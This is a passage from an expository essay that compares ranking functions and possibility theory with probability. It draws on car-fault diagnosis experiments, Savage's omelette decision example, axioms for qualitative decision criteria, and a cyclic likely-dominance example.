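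The team first tried five bases on 72 cases. The larger bases did best, so keeping information mattered more here than exact rank arithmetic. Bases of 0.1 and 0.2 gave the same average score, and 0.01 did slightly worse. The team used 0.1 from then on.

The plausible set contained 7 causes on average with one finding and 1.21 with all ten. Over the same range, the average score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.47 under both methods. The ranks scored slightly higher for intermediate numbers of findings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

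A small plausible set did not always contain the true cause. If the averages for ten findings cover the same cases, the set included the true cause at most about 58% of the time, since a higher share would have produced a higher score. The numerical method did no better on average. Henrion and colleagues attribute these results to the network, in which no findings can distinguish between the faults in some groups. The choice of cases probably contributed too, because it gave rare faults as much weight as common ones.

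### Why common faults are harder

The faults in the original network had an average prior probability (their probability before any findings) of 0.00036. To test whether the ranks would still work for less reliable cars, the team multiplied the odds of every fault by factors of up to 1,000. The table also gives the rank of the most common fault, derived from the mapping with base 0.1.

| Odds multiplied by | Average prior | Highest prior | Rank of the most common fault | Score of ranks against probabilities |
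|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00036 | 0.001 | 2 | about equal |
| 10 | 0.0036 | 0.0099 | 2 | about equal |
| 50 | 0.0175 | 0.048 | 1 | about equal |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.091 | 1 | about equal |
| 300 | 0.089 | 0.231 | 0 | much lower |
| 1,000 | 0.214 | 0.500 | 0 | much lower |

The two methods performed almost equally well up to an average prior of about 0.03, but beyond that the ranks did sharply worse. The drop appears at the first step where the most common fault has a prior above 0.1 and so gets rank 0. Rank 0 means that a person using these ranks does not disbelieve in the fault even before looking at the car.

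Ranks cannot distinguish a very common fault from a less common one if both have rank 0. Suppose one fault has a prior of 0.001 and another 0.000136. Their ranks are 2 and 3, so if the findings fit both equally well, only the first is plausible by rank. Multiplying their odds by 1,000 gives priors of 0.5 and 0.12. The first is still much more probable, but both now have rank 0 and are equally plausible by rank.

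Further evidence may not break the tie. Suppose either of two faults would stop the engine, and the mechanic finds that the first is present. If each fault had rank 2 before the engine failed to start, the second returns to rank 2, because the first explains the failure. If each had rank 0, the second stays at rank 0, and the plausible set still has two members.

The limit of 0.03 therefore depends on the base and the probability of the most common fault, as well as on the average. It also comes from a network with only twelve causes. With hundreds of causes, rarer faults could add up, as they do in the machine with many parts. Henrion and colleagues recommend ranks for diagnosing most machines and electronic devices, and perhaps for some medical problems in which every disease has a prior below 1%.

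### A forgiving score

Because the team derived the ranks from known probabilities, the experiment measures how much performance is lost by rounding good probabilities. It cannot show how well a network would perform if experts supplied the ranks. It also covers a single small domain, and the team wanted similar tests on larger and more complicated networks. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison. Some work on possibilistic networks has addressed other questions. For example, *Possibilistic networks parameter learning*, by Haddad, Leray and colleagues, compares two ways of learning such networks from data.

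In the closest follow-up, some of the same researchers kept the probabilities but added random errors to them, using three networks for liver and bile diseases with up to 245 variables (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 2013, *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*). Diagnoses became only modestly worse, even when the errors pushed most of the altered probabilities close to 0 or 1. One reason is that the correct final probabilities were often near 0 or 1, and errors in the inputs barely moved them. The researchers suggest this helps explain the car result.

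Another reason is that both experiments based their scores on the average probability given to the true fault. Suppose the findings make fault A 70% probable and fault B 30% probable. A method that reports these probabilities scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one whose plausible set contains only A averages 0.7. A method therefore scores higher by ruling out B, even though B is the true fault in three cases out of ten.

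A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score, and the medical paper acknowledges that its measure is not proper. The Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is proper. It gives the honest report an average penalty of 0.21 and the confident one 0.30. The near-equality in the car experiment is therefore good evidence that ranks can identify the most likely fault, but weak evidence that they preserve the right amount of uncertainty.

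### Comparing the order of suspicion

Darwiche and Goldszmidt compared how the two methods order the faults, which avoids the problem with the score. They used a car network from a group at Microsoft, with six faults and four findings. In every case the engine did not start. The other three findings were the fuel gauge, the lights and whether the engine turned over, and each had two possible values, which made eight cases. In each case they ordered the faults once by probability and once by rank.

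With a base of 0.2, the ranks and probabilities put the faults in the same order in all eight cases, except that some faults with different probabilities shared a rank. With a base of 0.02, the ranks put the wrong fault first in three cases. In one of these, the gauge reads empty, the lights work and the engine turns over. The most probable fault is an empty tank, followed by a bad fuel pump. The ranks reverse the two, so a mechanic who followed them would believe that the pump was bad and start there.

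Darwiche and Goldszmidt trace the error to the table that gives the probability of the engine starting for each combination of causes. For four combinations, both "starts" and "does not start" have rank 0 at the smaller base, so the ranks do not distinguish between them. With a base of 0.2, one of the two outcomes always has a positive rank.

Ranks and probabilities differed more on strength of belief than on order. In four of the eight cases, rank arithmetic with a base of 0.02 led to the belief that the fuel pump was bad. When Darwiche and Goldszmidt computed the final probabilities before translating them into ranks, all four cases left open whether the pump was bad. Giang and Shenoy cite the mismatches in the 1994 experiments as a reason for their order-preserving mapping. But their method needs the probability of every state before it can assign ranks, so an expert would still have to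 supply numbers.

### Chains and forks

Because of the differences in strength of belief, Darwiche and Goldszmidt analysed two simple structures. One is a chain, in which each event makes the next more likely. In their example, each event has probability 0.8 if the one before it occurred and 0.2 if not. Once the first event has occurred, the second has probability 0.8, the third 0.68 and the fourth 0.608. Far along the chain, the probability approaches one half, so knowing that the first event occurred is almost no help in predicting later ones.

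If the base is 0.2 and a probability of 0.2 has rank 1, a broken link has rank 1. An event can fail to occur only if some link before it breaks. As with the machine's parts, the number of links does not change the rank of a failure, so a person with these ranks believes in the hundredth event as firmly as in the second.

The other structure is a fork, in which one cause has several possible effects. Suppose the cause has probability 0.04, and each effect has probability 0.8 if the cause is present and 0.2 if it is absent. Observing some of the effects makes the cause more likely, and so makes a further effect more likely. With a base of 0.2, the cause has rank 2 and an unexpected effect has rank 1, and the two approaches compare as follows:

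| Effects observed | Probability of the cause | Probability of a further effect | Attitude to a further effect under ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.22 | disbelieved, firmness 1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | disbelieved, firmness 1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.44 | no belief either way |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.64 | believed, firmness 1 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.75 | believed, firmness 1 |

Each observation raises the probability of a further effect, but the increases shrink as the probability approaches 0.8. Under ranks, the first observation leaves the attitude to a further effect unchanged. Within the next two observations, that attitude changes from disbelief to belief, and later observations add nothing. Belief in the cause keeps getting firmer, but belief in an effect can never be firmer than the link between the two. In Darwiche and Goldszmidt's own illustration, the cause starts at rank 5, which delays the change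 but does not make it gradual.

Both examples involve predicting effects from causes. According to the medical paper, prediction should be more sensitive than diagnosis to imprecise numbers, and Henrion and colleagues note that their car network has few loops and only short chains. The car may therefore be an unusually favourable test for ranks.

### From diagnosis to decision

A mechanic also has to decide what to repair, and a wrong decision can be expensive. Both 1994 papers predicted, without testing it, that decisions would be at least as tolerant of rounding as diagnoses, on the grounds that a repair depends mostly on which fault ranks first.

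In *Order-of-Magnitude Influence Diagrams*, Marinescu and Wilson (2012) did test decisions, although not with the car. They reduced both probabilities and utilities to orders of magnitude. In one example, an oil prospector can pay for a seismic test before deciding whether to drill. The best plan, with an expected utility of 42.75, is to run the test and drill unless it gives the worst of three results. When the orders of magnitude use a base of 0.1, this plan ties with drilling without a test, which has an expected utility of only 20. With a base of 0.01, four plans tie, and with 0.001, all 128 possible plans do.

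They also generated random decision problems and sampled plans from those that tied for best. When all the utilities were positive, the median plan fell less than 10% short of the true optimum with a base of 0.5, but much further short with smaller bases. The best sampled plan was almost optimal in these problems, but the order-of-magnitude values gave no way to identify it. When some consequences were losses, the relative errors ranged over two or three orders of magnitude.

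Some of this loss comes from rounding the utilities, so the result does not isolate the effect of ranks. It does count against the expectation that decisions would be less sensitive to imprecision. Bonet and Pearl (2013), in *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs*, describe a related difficulty in decisions with many steps. Order-of-magnitude quantities do not grow when they are added, so total cost cannot distinguish one plan from another. They solve this by translating the ranks back into expressions containing an unspecified small number and doing ordinary arithmetic with those.

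### Are ranks easier to compute and to supply?

An imperfect approximation may still be worth using if it saves computation. Exact calculation with ranks is generally about as hard as with probabilities, and Henrion and colleagues expected only modest savings from replacing decimals with small whole numbers. Goldszmidt (2013), in *Fast Belief Update Using Order-of-Magnitude Probabilities*, achieved a larger saving with an algorithm that identifies only which values have rank 0. The algorithm is fast even in networks with loops, but it sometimes fails to rule out a value that the full ranks would exclude.

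Goldszmidt used the algorithm to decide which parts of a probability calculation to skip. On networks for evaluating plans, an exact calculation had about 20 million parts and took 9 hours. With a base of 0.1, the shortened calculation took nearly 4 minutes and left less than 0.05 of the probability unaccounted for on average. With a base of 0.01, it took about 6 minutes and left less than 0.002. On an enlarged version of the car network, calculating 32 of about 36,000 parts left an average of about 0.001 unaccounted for. These reductions come from using ranks to guide a numerical calculation, which still needs the original probabilities.

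The other practical claim, made but not tested in both 1994 papers, is that people find ranks easier to supply. The newest evidence is from psychology. *What I Disbelieve* (Go and Anderson, 2026) reports six experiments on how people assign ranks of disbelief. In the first two, with 168 students online and 63 in a laboratory, the typical ranks were sensible and similar across the groups. Participants most often rated the task's difficulty as 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. In a later learning task, participants' ranks matched the objective probabilities more closely than their probability estimates did.

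The participants did not follow the minimum rule, however. They ranked how surprising it would be to meet a native of Quebec who spoke only Spanish, only Urdu, or only one of the two. In the online group, the median ranks were 5 for Spanish, 10 for Urdu and 8 for "Spanish or Urdu". Under the rule, the rank for "Spanish or Urdu" should be no higher than the rank for Spanish, since anyone who speaks only Spanish fits both descriptions. Go and Anderson conclude that people tend to average the two ranks.

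That need not matter for a diagnostic network, because software would combine the ranks and the expert would supply only the inputs. The unit of rank matters more, because the software adds the rank of a fault to the rank of a finding given that fault, and the sum makes sense only if the expert used the same unit for both. Go and Anderson's participants chose their own scales, some going up to 10 and others to 100, so ranks from several experts would need a common unit before a network could combine them.

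## Savage's omelette: likelihood and value on one scale

Unlike a diagnosis, a decision depends on value as well as likelihood. Savage's example is a cook who has broken five eggs into a bowl for an omelette and has one more egg, which may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a cup to inspect it first, or throw it away unopened. A rotten egg in the bowl ruins the other five. Dubois and colleagues grade the six consequences from 6, the best, down to 1:

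| | Egg fresh | Egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette (6) | nothing to eat (1) |
| Break it into a cup | six-egg omelette, a cup to wash (5) | five-egg omelette, a cup to wash (3) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted (2) | five-egg omelette (4) |

The grades express only an order of preference. To calculate expected utilities, we also need to know how far apart the consequences are.

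### The distance between consequences

Suppose the grades happen to be the cook's utilities, and let p be the probability that the egg is fresh. The expected utility is 1 + 5p for the bowl, 3 + 2p for the cup and 4 − 2p for throwing the egg away. The cook should therefore use the bowl if p is above 2/3, throw the egg away if p is below 1/4, and use the cup in between.

Both thresholds depend on how much washing the cup lowers utility. *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) builds the utilities from separate parts: the omelette, the washing-up, the waste of a good egg and the loss of the whole meal. In the table, washing the cup lowers utility by 1. If the egg is rotten, using the cup adds 3 compared with the bowl, because the cook has a five-egg omelette (4) instead of nothing (1). The cup is therefore better than the bowl when 3(1 − p) exceeds 1. If the egg is fresh,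 using the cup adds 4 compared with throwing the egg away, because the cook gets a six-egg omelette (6) instead of a five-egg one (4) and doesn't waste a good egg (2). The cup is therefore better than throwing the egg away when 4p exceeds 1.

A second cook is making the only meal of the day for a hungry family, so having nothing to eat has utility −20 instead of 1. Using the cup now saves 24 units of utility if the egg is rotten, and the threshold for using the bowl rises to 23/24, or about 0.96. If the probability that the egg is good is 0.9, the first cook should use the bowl and the second should use the cup.

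A third cook has the first cook's utilities but hates washing up, so the two consequences that involve a cup have utilities 4.1 and 2.1 instead of 5 and 3. The cup is then never the best choice. The cook should throw the egg away if p is below 3/7 and use the bowl if p is above 3/7.

All three cooks rank the six consequences the same way. A purely ordinal rule uses only this ranking and how likely the egg is to be fresh, so it must select the same act for all three.

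Expected utility also misses a difference between the acts in this example. A cook who breaks the egg finds out whether it was fresh, and so knows how throwing it away would have turned out, while a cook who throws it away unopened never learns what would have happened if it had gone into the bowl. Regret theory, which compares what a person got with what they could have got, can take this difference into account. Expected utility and the possibilistic criteria cannot, because they score each act only by its own consequences.

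### The pessimistic and optimistic criteria

Suppose instead that the cook has only grades of possibility, not probabilities. We can put these on the same six-step scale as the consequences, from 1 for impossible to 6 for not surprising at all. Using a shared scale assumes that the cook can compare a grade of possibility with a grade of value.

Write π(s) for the possibility of state s and u(f(s)) for the grade of the consequence of act f in that state. The pessimistic criterion gives f the score

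V⁻(f) = min over all states s of max{7 − π(s), u(f(s))}.

Subtracting π(s) from 7 reverses the scale, so 7 − π(s) is high for a very surprising state, and even a terrible consequence there cannot lower the act's score much. For a state that is not surprising at all, 7 − π(s) is only 1 and the consequence counts in full. An act therefore scores well only if it has good consequences in every reasonably plausible state.

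The optimistic criterion gives f the score

V⁺(f) = max over all states s of min{π(s), u(f(s))}.

Here a single plausible state with a good consequence is enough for a high score.

For example, suppose a fresh egg has possibility 6 and a rotten one has possibility 5. The pessimistic scores are:

- Bowl: min{max(1, 6), max(2, 1)} = 2
- Cup: min{max(1, 5), max(2, 3)} = 3
- Throw away: min{max(1, 2), max(2, 4)} = 2

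The pessimistic cook therefore uses the cup. At least one of the two states must have possibility 6, so the cook can have eleven different opinions about the egg. The scores are in the order bowl, cup, throw away:

| Possibility of fresh | Possibility of rotten | Pessimistic scores | Pessimistic choice | Optimistic scores | Optimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6, 5, 2 | bowl | 6, 5, 2 | bowl |
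| 6 | 2 | 5, 5, 2 | bowl or cup | 6, 5, 2 | bowl |
| 6 | 3 | 4, 4, 2 | bowl or cup | 6, 5, 3 | bowl |
| 6 | 4 | 3, 3, 2 | bowl or cup | 6, 5, 4 | bowl |
| 6 | 5 | 2, 3, 2 | cup | 6, 5, 4 | bowl |
| 6 | 6 | 1, 3, 2 | cup | 6, 5, 4 | bowl |
| 5 | 6 | 1, 3, 2 | cup | 5, 5, 4 | bowl or cup |
| 4 | 6 | 1, 3, 3 | cup or throw away | 4, 4, 4 | any |
| 3 | 6 | 1, 3, 4 | throw away | 3, 3, 4 | throw away |
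| 2 | 6 | 1, 3, 4 | throw away | 2, 3, 4 | throw away |
| 1 | 6 | 1, 3, 4 | throw away | 1, 3, 4 | throw away |

The middle row represents ignorance, since neither a fresh egg nor a rotten one would be surprising. Here the pessimist uses the cup and the optimist uses the bowl. The optimist never strictly prefers the cup. A likely-dominance rule, which needs no shared scale, never singles out the cup either.

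The pessimist's choices follow the same broad pattern as expected utility, from the bowl to the cup to throwing the egg away. But the pessimist strictly prefers the bowl only if a rotten egg is impossible. *Using arguments for making decisions* (2012) suggests breaking the pessimist's ties with the optimistic score. This settles the three ties between the bowl and the cup in favour of the bowl, but leaves the tie between the cup and throwing the egg away.

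We can also compare the approaches by starting from a probability. With base one tenth, both states have rank 0, which corresponds to possibility 6, whenever p is strictly between 0.1 and 0.9. Throughout this range, the pessimist uses the cup. At p = 0.8, the cup is right for the cook with the hungry family but too cautious for the first cook, who should use the bowl.

### Medians instead of averages

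Both criteria are special cases of a more general formula, the Sugeno integral. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, describe it as a median that replaces the average used in expected utility. If an act has one good and one bad consequence, its score is the median of three grades: the value of the good consequence, the value of the bad consequence, and the person's confidence in the event that leads to the good one.

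For the cup, the three grades are 5, 3 and the cook's confidence that the egg is fresh. The pessimist measures this confidence by necessity, which is 7 minus the possibility of a rotten egg. The optimist measures it by the possibility of a fresh egg. If a fresh egg has possibility 6 and a rotten one 3, the pessimist's confidence is 4 and the cup scores 4, while the optimist's confidence is 6 and the cup scores 5.

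For an act with any number of consequences, the formula is

max over all consequences x of min{u(x), σ(f yields x or better)},

where σ is the person's confidence in an event. The only conditions on σ are that the impossible event gets the bottom grade, the certain event gets the top grade, and no event gets a lower grade than an event it contains.

A Sugeno integral, like a median, can stay the same when an average would change. Suppose someone has a ticket for a draw whose prize is a trip to the seaside, and the organizers replace it with a trip to the mountains, which the ticket holder likes less. If the ticket holder maximizes expected utility and winning is possible but not certain, the new ticket is worth less than both the old one and a guaranteed mountain trip. Under a Sugeno integral, the new ticket is worth the same as the old one if winning is not plausible enough, and the same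 as the guaranteed mountain trip if it is.

### Comparing a bet with a sure thing

Dubois and colleagues show that Savage's framework already contains a shared scale for likelihood and value. Savage assumes that a person can rank all acts, including bets on events and acts that have the same consequence in every state. Breaking the egg into the bowl is effectively a bet on freshness, with the best consequence if the egg is fresh and the worst if it is not. Suppose a guaranteed five-egg omelette with a cup to wash has grade 3, and a pessimistic cook finds the bet exactly as good. The cook's certainty that the egg is fresh then also has grade 3.

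These comparisons let the pessimistic criterion take account of some of what the order of consequences leaves out. A cook may think a rotten egg fairly surprising and find the bet as good as a five-egg omelette, grade 4, in which case the bowl and the cup tie. If the cook has a hungry family, the same bet may be only as good as wasting a good egg, grade 2, and the cup ranks higher. The conversion from grades of plausibility to grades of value has changed, while the order of the consequences and the cook's opinion of the egg have stayed the same. *Using arguments for making decisions* explains that this conversion determines which states count as highly plausible for the decision.

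The possibilistic response is still coarse. With expected utility, the cook can calculate how far a threshold should move when the value of the worst consequence drops from 1 to −20, while the possibilistic cook has to judge the new conversion between likelihood and value directly. People who doubt they can make such comparisons have reason to reject the shared scale, even if they can rank the consequences and the states separately.

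### Axioms for the two criteria

In *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, Dubois and Prade (1995) gave the pessimistic criterion a foundation modelled on von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They considered preferences among possibility distributions over consequences rather than among lotteries with known probabilities. Their criterion generalizes Wald's rule, which judges an act by its worst possible consequence. The two agree under total ignorance, but the possibilistic version gives less weight to surprising consequences when ignorance is partial.

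Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, restate a later version of the axioms:

- **Ranking:** The person can compare any two distributions, and the comparisons are transitive.
- **Uncertainty aversion:** If no consequence is more possible under one distribution than under another, the first is at least as good.
- **Substitution:** If two distributions are equally good, replacing one with the other inside a larger lottery makes no difference.
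- **Continuity:** Every distribution is as good as some lottery between the best and worst consequences in which the best is fully possible.

Under the uncertainty aversion axiom, more precise information is never worse. The optimistic criterion reverses this, so leaving more consequences open is never worse. The continuity axiom also changes, with the worst consequence now fully possible.

A second line of work starts from preferences among acts, as Savage did. In *Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* (2001), Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin gave conditions on such preferences for both criteria. Their paper on Sugeno integrals covers the more general case and needs only finitely many states, whereas Savage's theorem needs infinitely many. It assumes that the person can rank all acts, does not find all consequences equally good, and never ranks an act lower because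 one of its consequences has improved. Two further axioms concern limits on what an act can yield:

- If g is better than f, and a guaranteed consequence y is also better than f, then g is still better than f when y becomes the most that g can yield.
- If f is better than g, and also better than a guaranteed y, then f is still better than g when y becomes the least that g can yield.

Expected utility violates both. The paper illustrates the first with an example in which each act has two possible payoffs, with probabilities 0.93 and 0.07. Act f yields 3 or 100, for an expected utility of 9.79. Act g yields 1,000 or 2, for an expected utility of 930.14. Both g and a guaranteed 10 are better than f, but if g can yield at most 10, its expected utility falls to 9.44 and f is better. Much of g's value came from the size of its large payoff, and a median does not depend on how far that payoff exceeds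 10.

Dubois and colleagues obtain the pessimistic criterion by strengthening the first of these axioms. Under an equivalent condition, which they call pessimism, if replacing part of f with the corresponding part of g improves f, then replacing only the other part does not.

In the cook's decision under ignorance, for example, throwing the egg away has a consequence of grade 2 if the egg is fresh and 4 if it is rotten, so its pessimistic score is 2. If the consequence for a fresh egg improves from 2 to 5, the score rises to 4. If only the consequence for a rotten egg improves, from 4 to 6, the score stays at 2. At even odds, expected utility would rise from 3 to 4.5 with the first improvement and to 4 with the second. The axiom therefore implies that a cook who would pay a little for each improvement on its own is not using the pessimistic criterion.

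### The objection to uncertainty aversion

Giang and Shenoy find the uncertainty aversion axiom unreasonable. They compare a guaranteed worst prize with a lottery in which the best and worst prizes are both fully possible. Suppose one option is a certain loss of $1,000, and the other is either the same loss or a gain of $1,000,000, with neither result surprising. The certain loss is the more precise prospect, so by the axiom it must be at least as good as the lottery. The pessimistic criterion gives both options the bottom grade, so they tie.

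This tie violates strict dominance, the principle that people should prefer an act that is at least as good in every state and better in one they consider possible. Under expected utility, any positive probability of winning the million makes the lottery better. The optimistic criterion has the opposite problem, since it ranks a guaranteed $1,000,000 equal to the lottery that could lead to a loss.

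Defenders can reply that a tie does not require anyone to choose the certain loss, and that a refinement could break the tie. This answers the practical complaint, but not the objection to the axiom. Knowing exactly what will happen is little comfort when the outcome is the worst consequence. Giang and Shenoy argue that the axiom confuses how informative a prospect is with how desirable it is.

The omelette example has the same problem. Across the six rows of the table where a rotten egg has possibility 6, the possibility of a fresh egg falls from 6 to 1, but the bowl's pessimistic score stays at 1. A pessimist therefore rates breaking the egg into the bowl the same whether they know nothing about the egg's condition or are certain it is rotten.

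Giang and Shenoy also object to having a separate theory for each temperament. In expected utility theory, a cautious person and a bold one can follow the same axioms and differ in the shape of their utility functions. In the possibilistic theory, people must first decide whether they are pessimists or optimists, and some may not know which they are.

Giang and Shenoy's alternative gives each prospect a pair of grades, one for the possibility of the best consequence and one for the possibility of the worst. On the six-step scale, the certain loss is (1, 6), the open lottery is (6, 6) and the certain million is (6, 1). A prospect gets better as the first grade rises or the second falls, so the lottery is now strictly between the two certain prospects. For every other consequence, the person has to find an equally good pair. The pessimistic criterion is the special case in which every consequence's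 pair has 6 as its first grade. Even the certainty of the worst consequence is then equivalent to (6, 6), which Giang and Shenoy reject.

### Ignorance and even odds

Supporters of possibility theory often say that it can represent ignorance, while probability cannot. A probability of one half for each state might describe either a fair coin or a question the person knows nothing about. We can test this claim by dividing the states more finely.

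Suppose a cook knows nothing about the egg and gives equal probability to every state on a list. Using the original utilities, the cook's choice depends on how the list describes the egg:

| States on the list | Probability of fresh | Choice by expected utility | Possibility of fresh and of rotten | Pessimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, rotten | 1/2 | cup | 6 and 6 | cup |
| Fresh, four kinds of rotten | 1/5 | throw away | 6 and 6 | cup |
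| Three kinds of fresh, rotten | 3/4 | bowl | 6 and 6 | cup |

The maximum rule keeps the possibility grades the same in all three rows. The same rule misleads the owner of the machine with many parts, but it is an advantage here, since listing more ways for an egg to be rotten is not evidence that it is rotten.

The changing choices are a reason not to give equal probabilities to whatever states are listed, but they are not a reason to reject probability itself. A second cook who draws the egg at random from a bag containing one fresh egg and one rotten egg knows that the probability of a fresh egg is one half. Listing four kinds of rot only divides the other half among them.

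Possibility grades represent ignorance consistently, but they do not distinguish the first cook, who is ignorant of the odds, from the second, who knows they are even. Neither cook would be surprised by a fresh egg or a rotten one, so both give each state possibility 6 and make the same choices. The second cook can say that a fresh egg is more likely than red on a wheel that is one quarter red, while the first has no basis for the comparison. Possibility grades do not show this difference either, because red would not be surprising and so also gets possibility 6.

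*Subjective foundation of possibility theory* (Giang, 2016) discusses two axioms for complete ignorance, from work by the economists Leonid Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow in the early 1950s. The first is that relabelling the states does not change an act's value, and the second is that deleting a state with the same consequence as another does not change it either.

No probability function can satisfy both axioms. The first requires all states to have equal probability, since otherwise swapping the labels of a likely state and an unlikely one could change an act's value. An act with one good consequence and two identical bad ones then has a 1/3 probability of turning out well. Deleting one of the identical bad consequences raises that probability to 1/2, which makes the act better and violates the second axiom.

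Hurwicz and Arrow added two standard axioms and proved that only the best and worst consequences of an act matter. One act is at least as good as another if its best consequence is at least as good as the other's best and its worst is at least as good as the other's worst. The cup's consequences range from 3 to 5 and those of throwing the egg away from 2 to 4, so an ignorant cook should find the cup at least as good. The bowl's consequences range from 1 to 6, which includes both other ranges, so the theorem does not determine how the bowl compares with either act.

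Giang fills this gap with a number τ (tau), the value a person places on complete ignorance across the whole range of prizes. Under ignorance, an act is worth whatever point between its worst and best consequences is closest to τ. Applied to the omelette's six grades, this gives:

| τ | Bowl | Cup | Throw away | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | cup |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | cup |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | any |
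| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | any |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | bowl or cup |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | bowl |

At τ = 1 the cook judges each act by its worst consequence, and at τ = 6 by its best. Values in between represent intermediate attitudes within a single theory, but the middle ones give this cook no guidance.

Giang distinguishes ignorance from even odds by using probabilities for questions where the person has them and τ for questions where the person is ignorant. Suppose a cook has utility proportional to money and would value a prize of either $0 or $100 at $20 when completely ignorant about which it will be. A fair coin toss for $100 is worth $50 to this cook, while a bet that pays $100 or nothing on an egg the cook knows nothing about is worth $20.

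This distinction makes the value of a contract depend on the order in which independent events are revealed. Suppose a contract pays the cook $100 if a fair coin lands heads and the egg is fresh, or if it lands tails and the egg is rotten. If the coin is tossed first, either result leaves the cook with a bet on the unknown egg, so the contract is worth $20. If the egg is opened first, either result leaves a fair coin toss for $100, so the contract is worth $50. With any single probability for a fresh egg, the contract would be worth $50 in either order. Giang accepts the difference and gives up the principle that the order of two independent events cannot matter, arguing that keeping it would force an ignorant person to adopt probabilities.

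## Three bets with no best one: likelihood and value on separate scales

The pessimistic and optimistic criteria require the cook to compare grades of plausibility with grades of value. Fargier and Perny (1999), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, use a small example to show how much can depend on this comparison. Act f yields the best or the worst of four consequences, and act g yields one of the two in between:

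| | Likelier state (possibility 1) | Less likely state (possibility 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| f | best | worst |
| g | second best | third best |

If the consequences have grades 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the pessimistic scores are 0.4 for f and 0.3 for g. If the grades are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the scores are 0.6 for f and 0.7 for g. The consequences and the states are each in the same order in both cases, but the preference reverses because the grades have moved from below 0.5 to above it. Someone who can rank the consequences and the events separately, but cannot compare the two rankings, has no way to choose between these sets of grades.

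### The likely-dominance rule

Dubois, Fargier and Prade proposed the likely-dominance rule in 1997, and it needs only the two rankings. Under this rule, a person prefers f to g when f doing better than g is more likely than g doing better than f. If the two events are equally likely, the acts tie. In the example above, f does better in the likelier state, so the rule favours f whatever grades the consequences have.

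Unlike the pessimistic criterion, the rule also satisfies strict dominance and Savage's sure-thing principle. Because of strict dominance, it ranks a lottery that might pay $1,000,000 and otherwise loses $1,000 above a certain loss of $1,000, while the pessimistic criterion ranks the two equally. Under the sure-thing principle, a preference between two acts does not depend on what they yield in states where they have the same outcome. The rule satisfies this principle because those states favour neither act.

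### Bets that beat each other in a circle

Dubois and colleagues test the rule on three bets. There are six states, and the probabilities are known:

| State | Probability | Payoff of f | Payoff of g | Payoff of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 2/9 | 5 | 0 | −25 |
| s₂ | 1/9 | 100 | −15 | 0 |
| s₃ | 1/9 | 0 | 100 | −40 |
| s₄ | 2/9 | 0 | −10 | 20 |
| s₅ | 1/9 | −10 | 0 | 40 |
| s₆ | 2/9 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
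| Expected utility | | 80/9 | 85/9 | −10/9 |

If the payoffs are utilities, g is the best bet, f is slightly worse and h is much worse. The likely-dominance rule compares the bets in pairs:

- f does better than g in s₁, s₂ and s₄, which have a total probability of 5/9.
- g does better than h in s₁, s₃ and s₆, which also total 5/9.
- h does better than f in s₄, s₅ and s₆, which again total 5/9.

A person who follows the rule therefore prefers f to g, g to h and h to f, so whichever bet they hold, they would rather have one of the others.

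Such a person can lose money for certain through a series of exchanges that philosophers call a money pump. Suppose they hold g and can pay 1 to exchange it for f, then 1 to exchange f for h, and then 1 to exchange h for g. In every state the payoffs of any two bets differ by at least 5, so a fee of 1 never changes which bet does better, and the person accepts each exchange. They end up with g again and are 3 poorer in every state.

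Expected utility cannot produce a cycle, and the arithmetic shows why:

| Comparison | Probability of doing better minus probability of doing worse | Difference in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| f against g | 1/9 | −5/9 |
| g against h | 1/9 | 95/9 |
| h against f | 1/9 | −90/9 |

The last column adds up to 0 because each bet's expected utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the three differences can't all be positive. The middle column doesn't have to cancel in this way.

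In every state, one bet has a positive payoff, one has zero and one has a negative payoff. Dubois and colleagues note that the cycle survives any change to the payoffs that preserves these signs. If h yields 400 instead of 40 in s₅, the rule gives the same three preferences, even though h's expected utility rises to 350/9, the highest of the three. The preferences also stay the same if f yields 1 instead of 100 in s₂, even though f's expected utility falls to −19/9, the lowest of the three.

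Bouyssou and Pirlot (2005), in *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty*, regard this insensitivity to size as the main distinctive feature of the rule. Their general model, which covers both approaches, measures the difference between two acts' consequences in each state and then combines these differences to compare the acts. Expected utility can use any number of sizes of difference, while the likely-dominance rule uses only three (better, equal and worse). The rule gives f's advantage of 115 over g in s₂ half the weight of f's advantage of 5 in s₁, because s₁ is twice as probable. Bouyssou and Pirlot prove that four conditions on preferences, none of which involves transitivity, single out the likely-dominance rule within their model when combined with the requirement that every act is at least as good as itself.

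### States as voters

The Marquis de Condorcet discovered the same kind of cycle in elections in the eighteenth century. If we treat each ninth of probability as one voter and each bet as a candidate, the example becomes an election with nine voters:

| State | Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 2 | f, g, h |
| s₂ | 1 | f, h, g |
| s₃ | 1 | g, f, h |
| s₄ | 2 | h, f, g |
| s₅ | 1 | h, g, f |
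| s₆ | 2 | g, h, f |

Every candidate loses to one of the others by five votes to four, although no individual voter has cyclic preferences.

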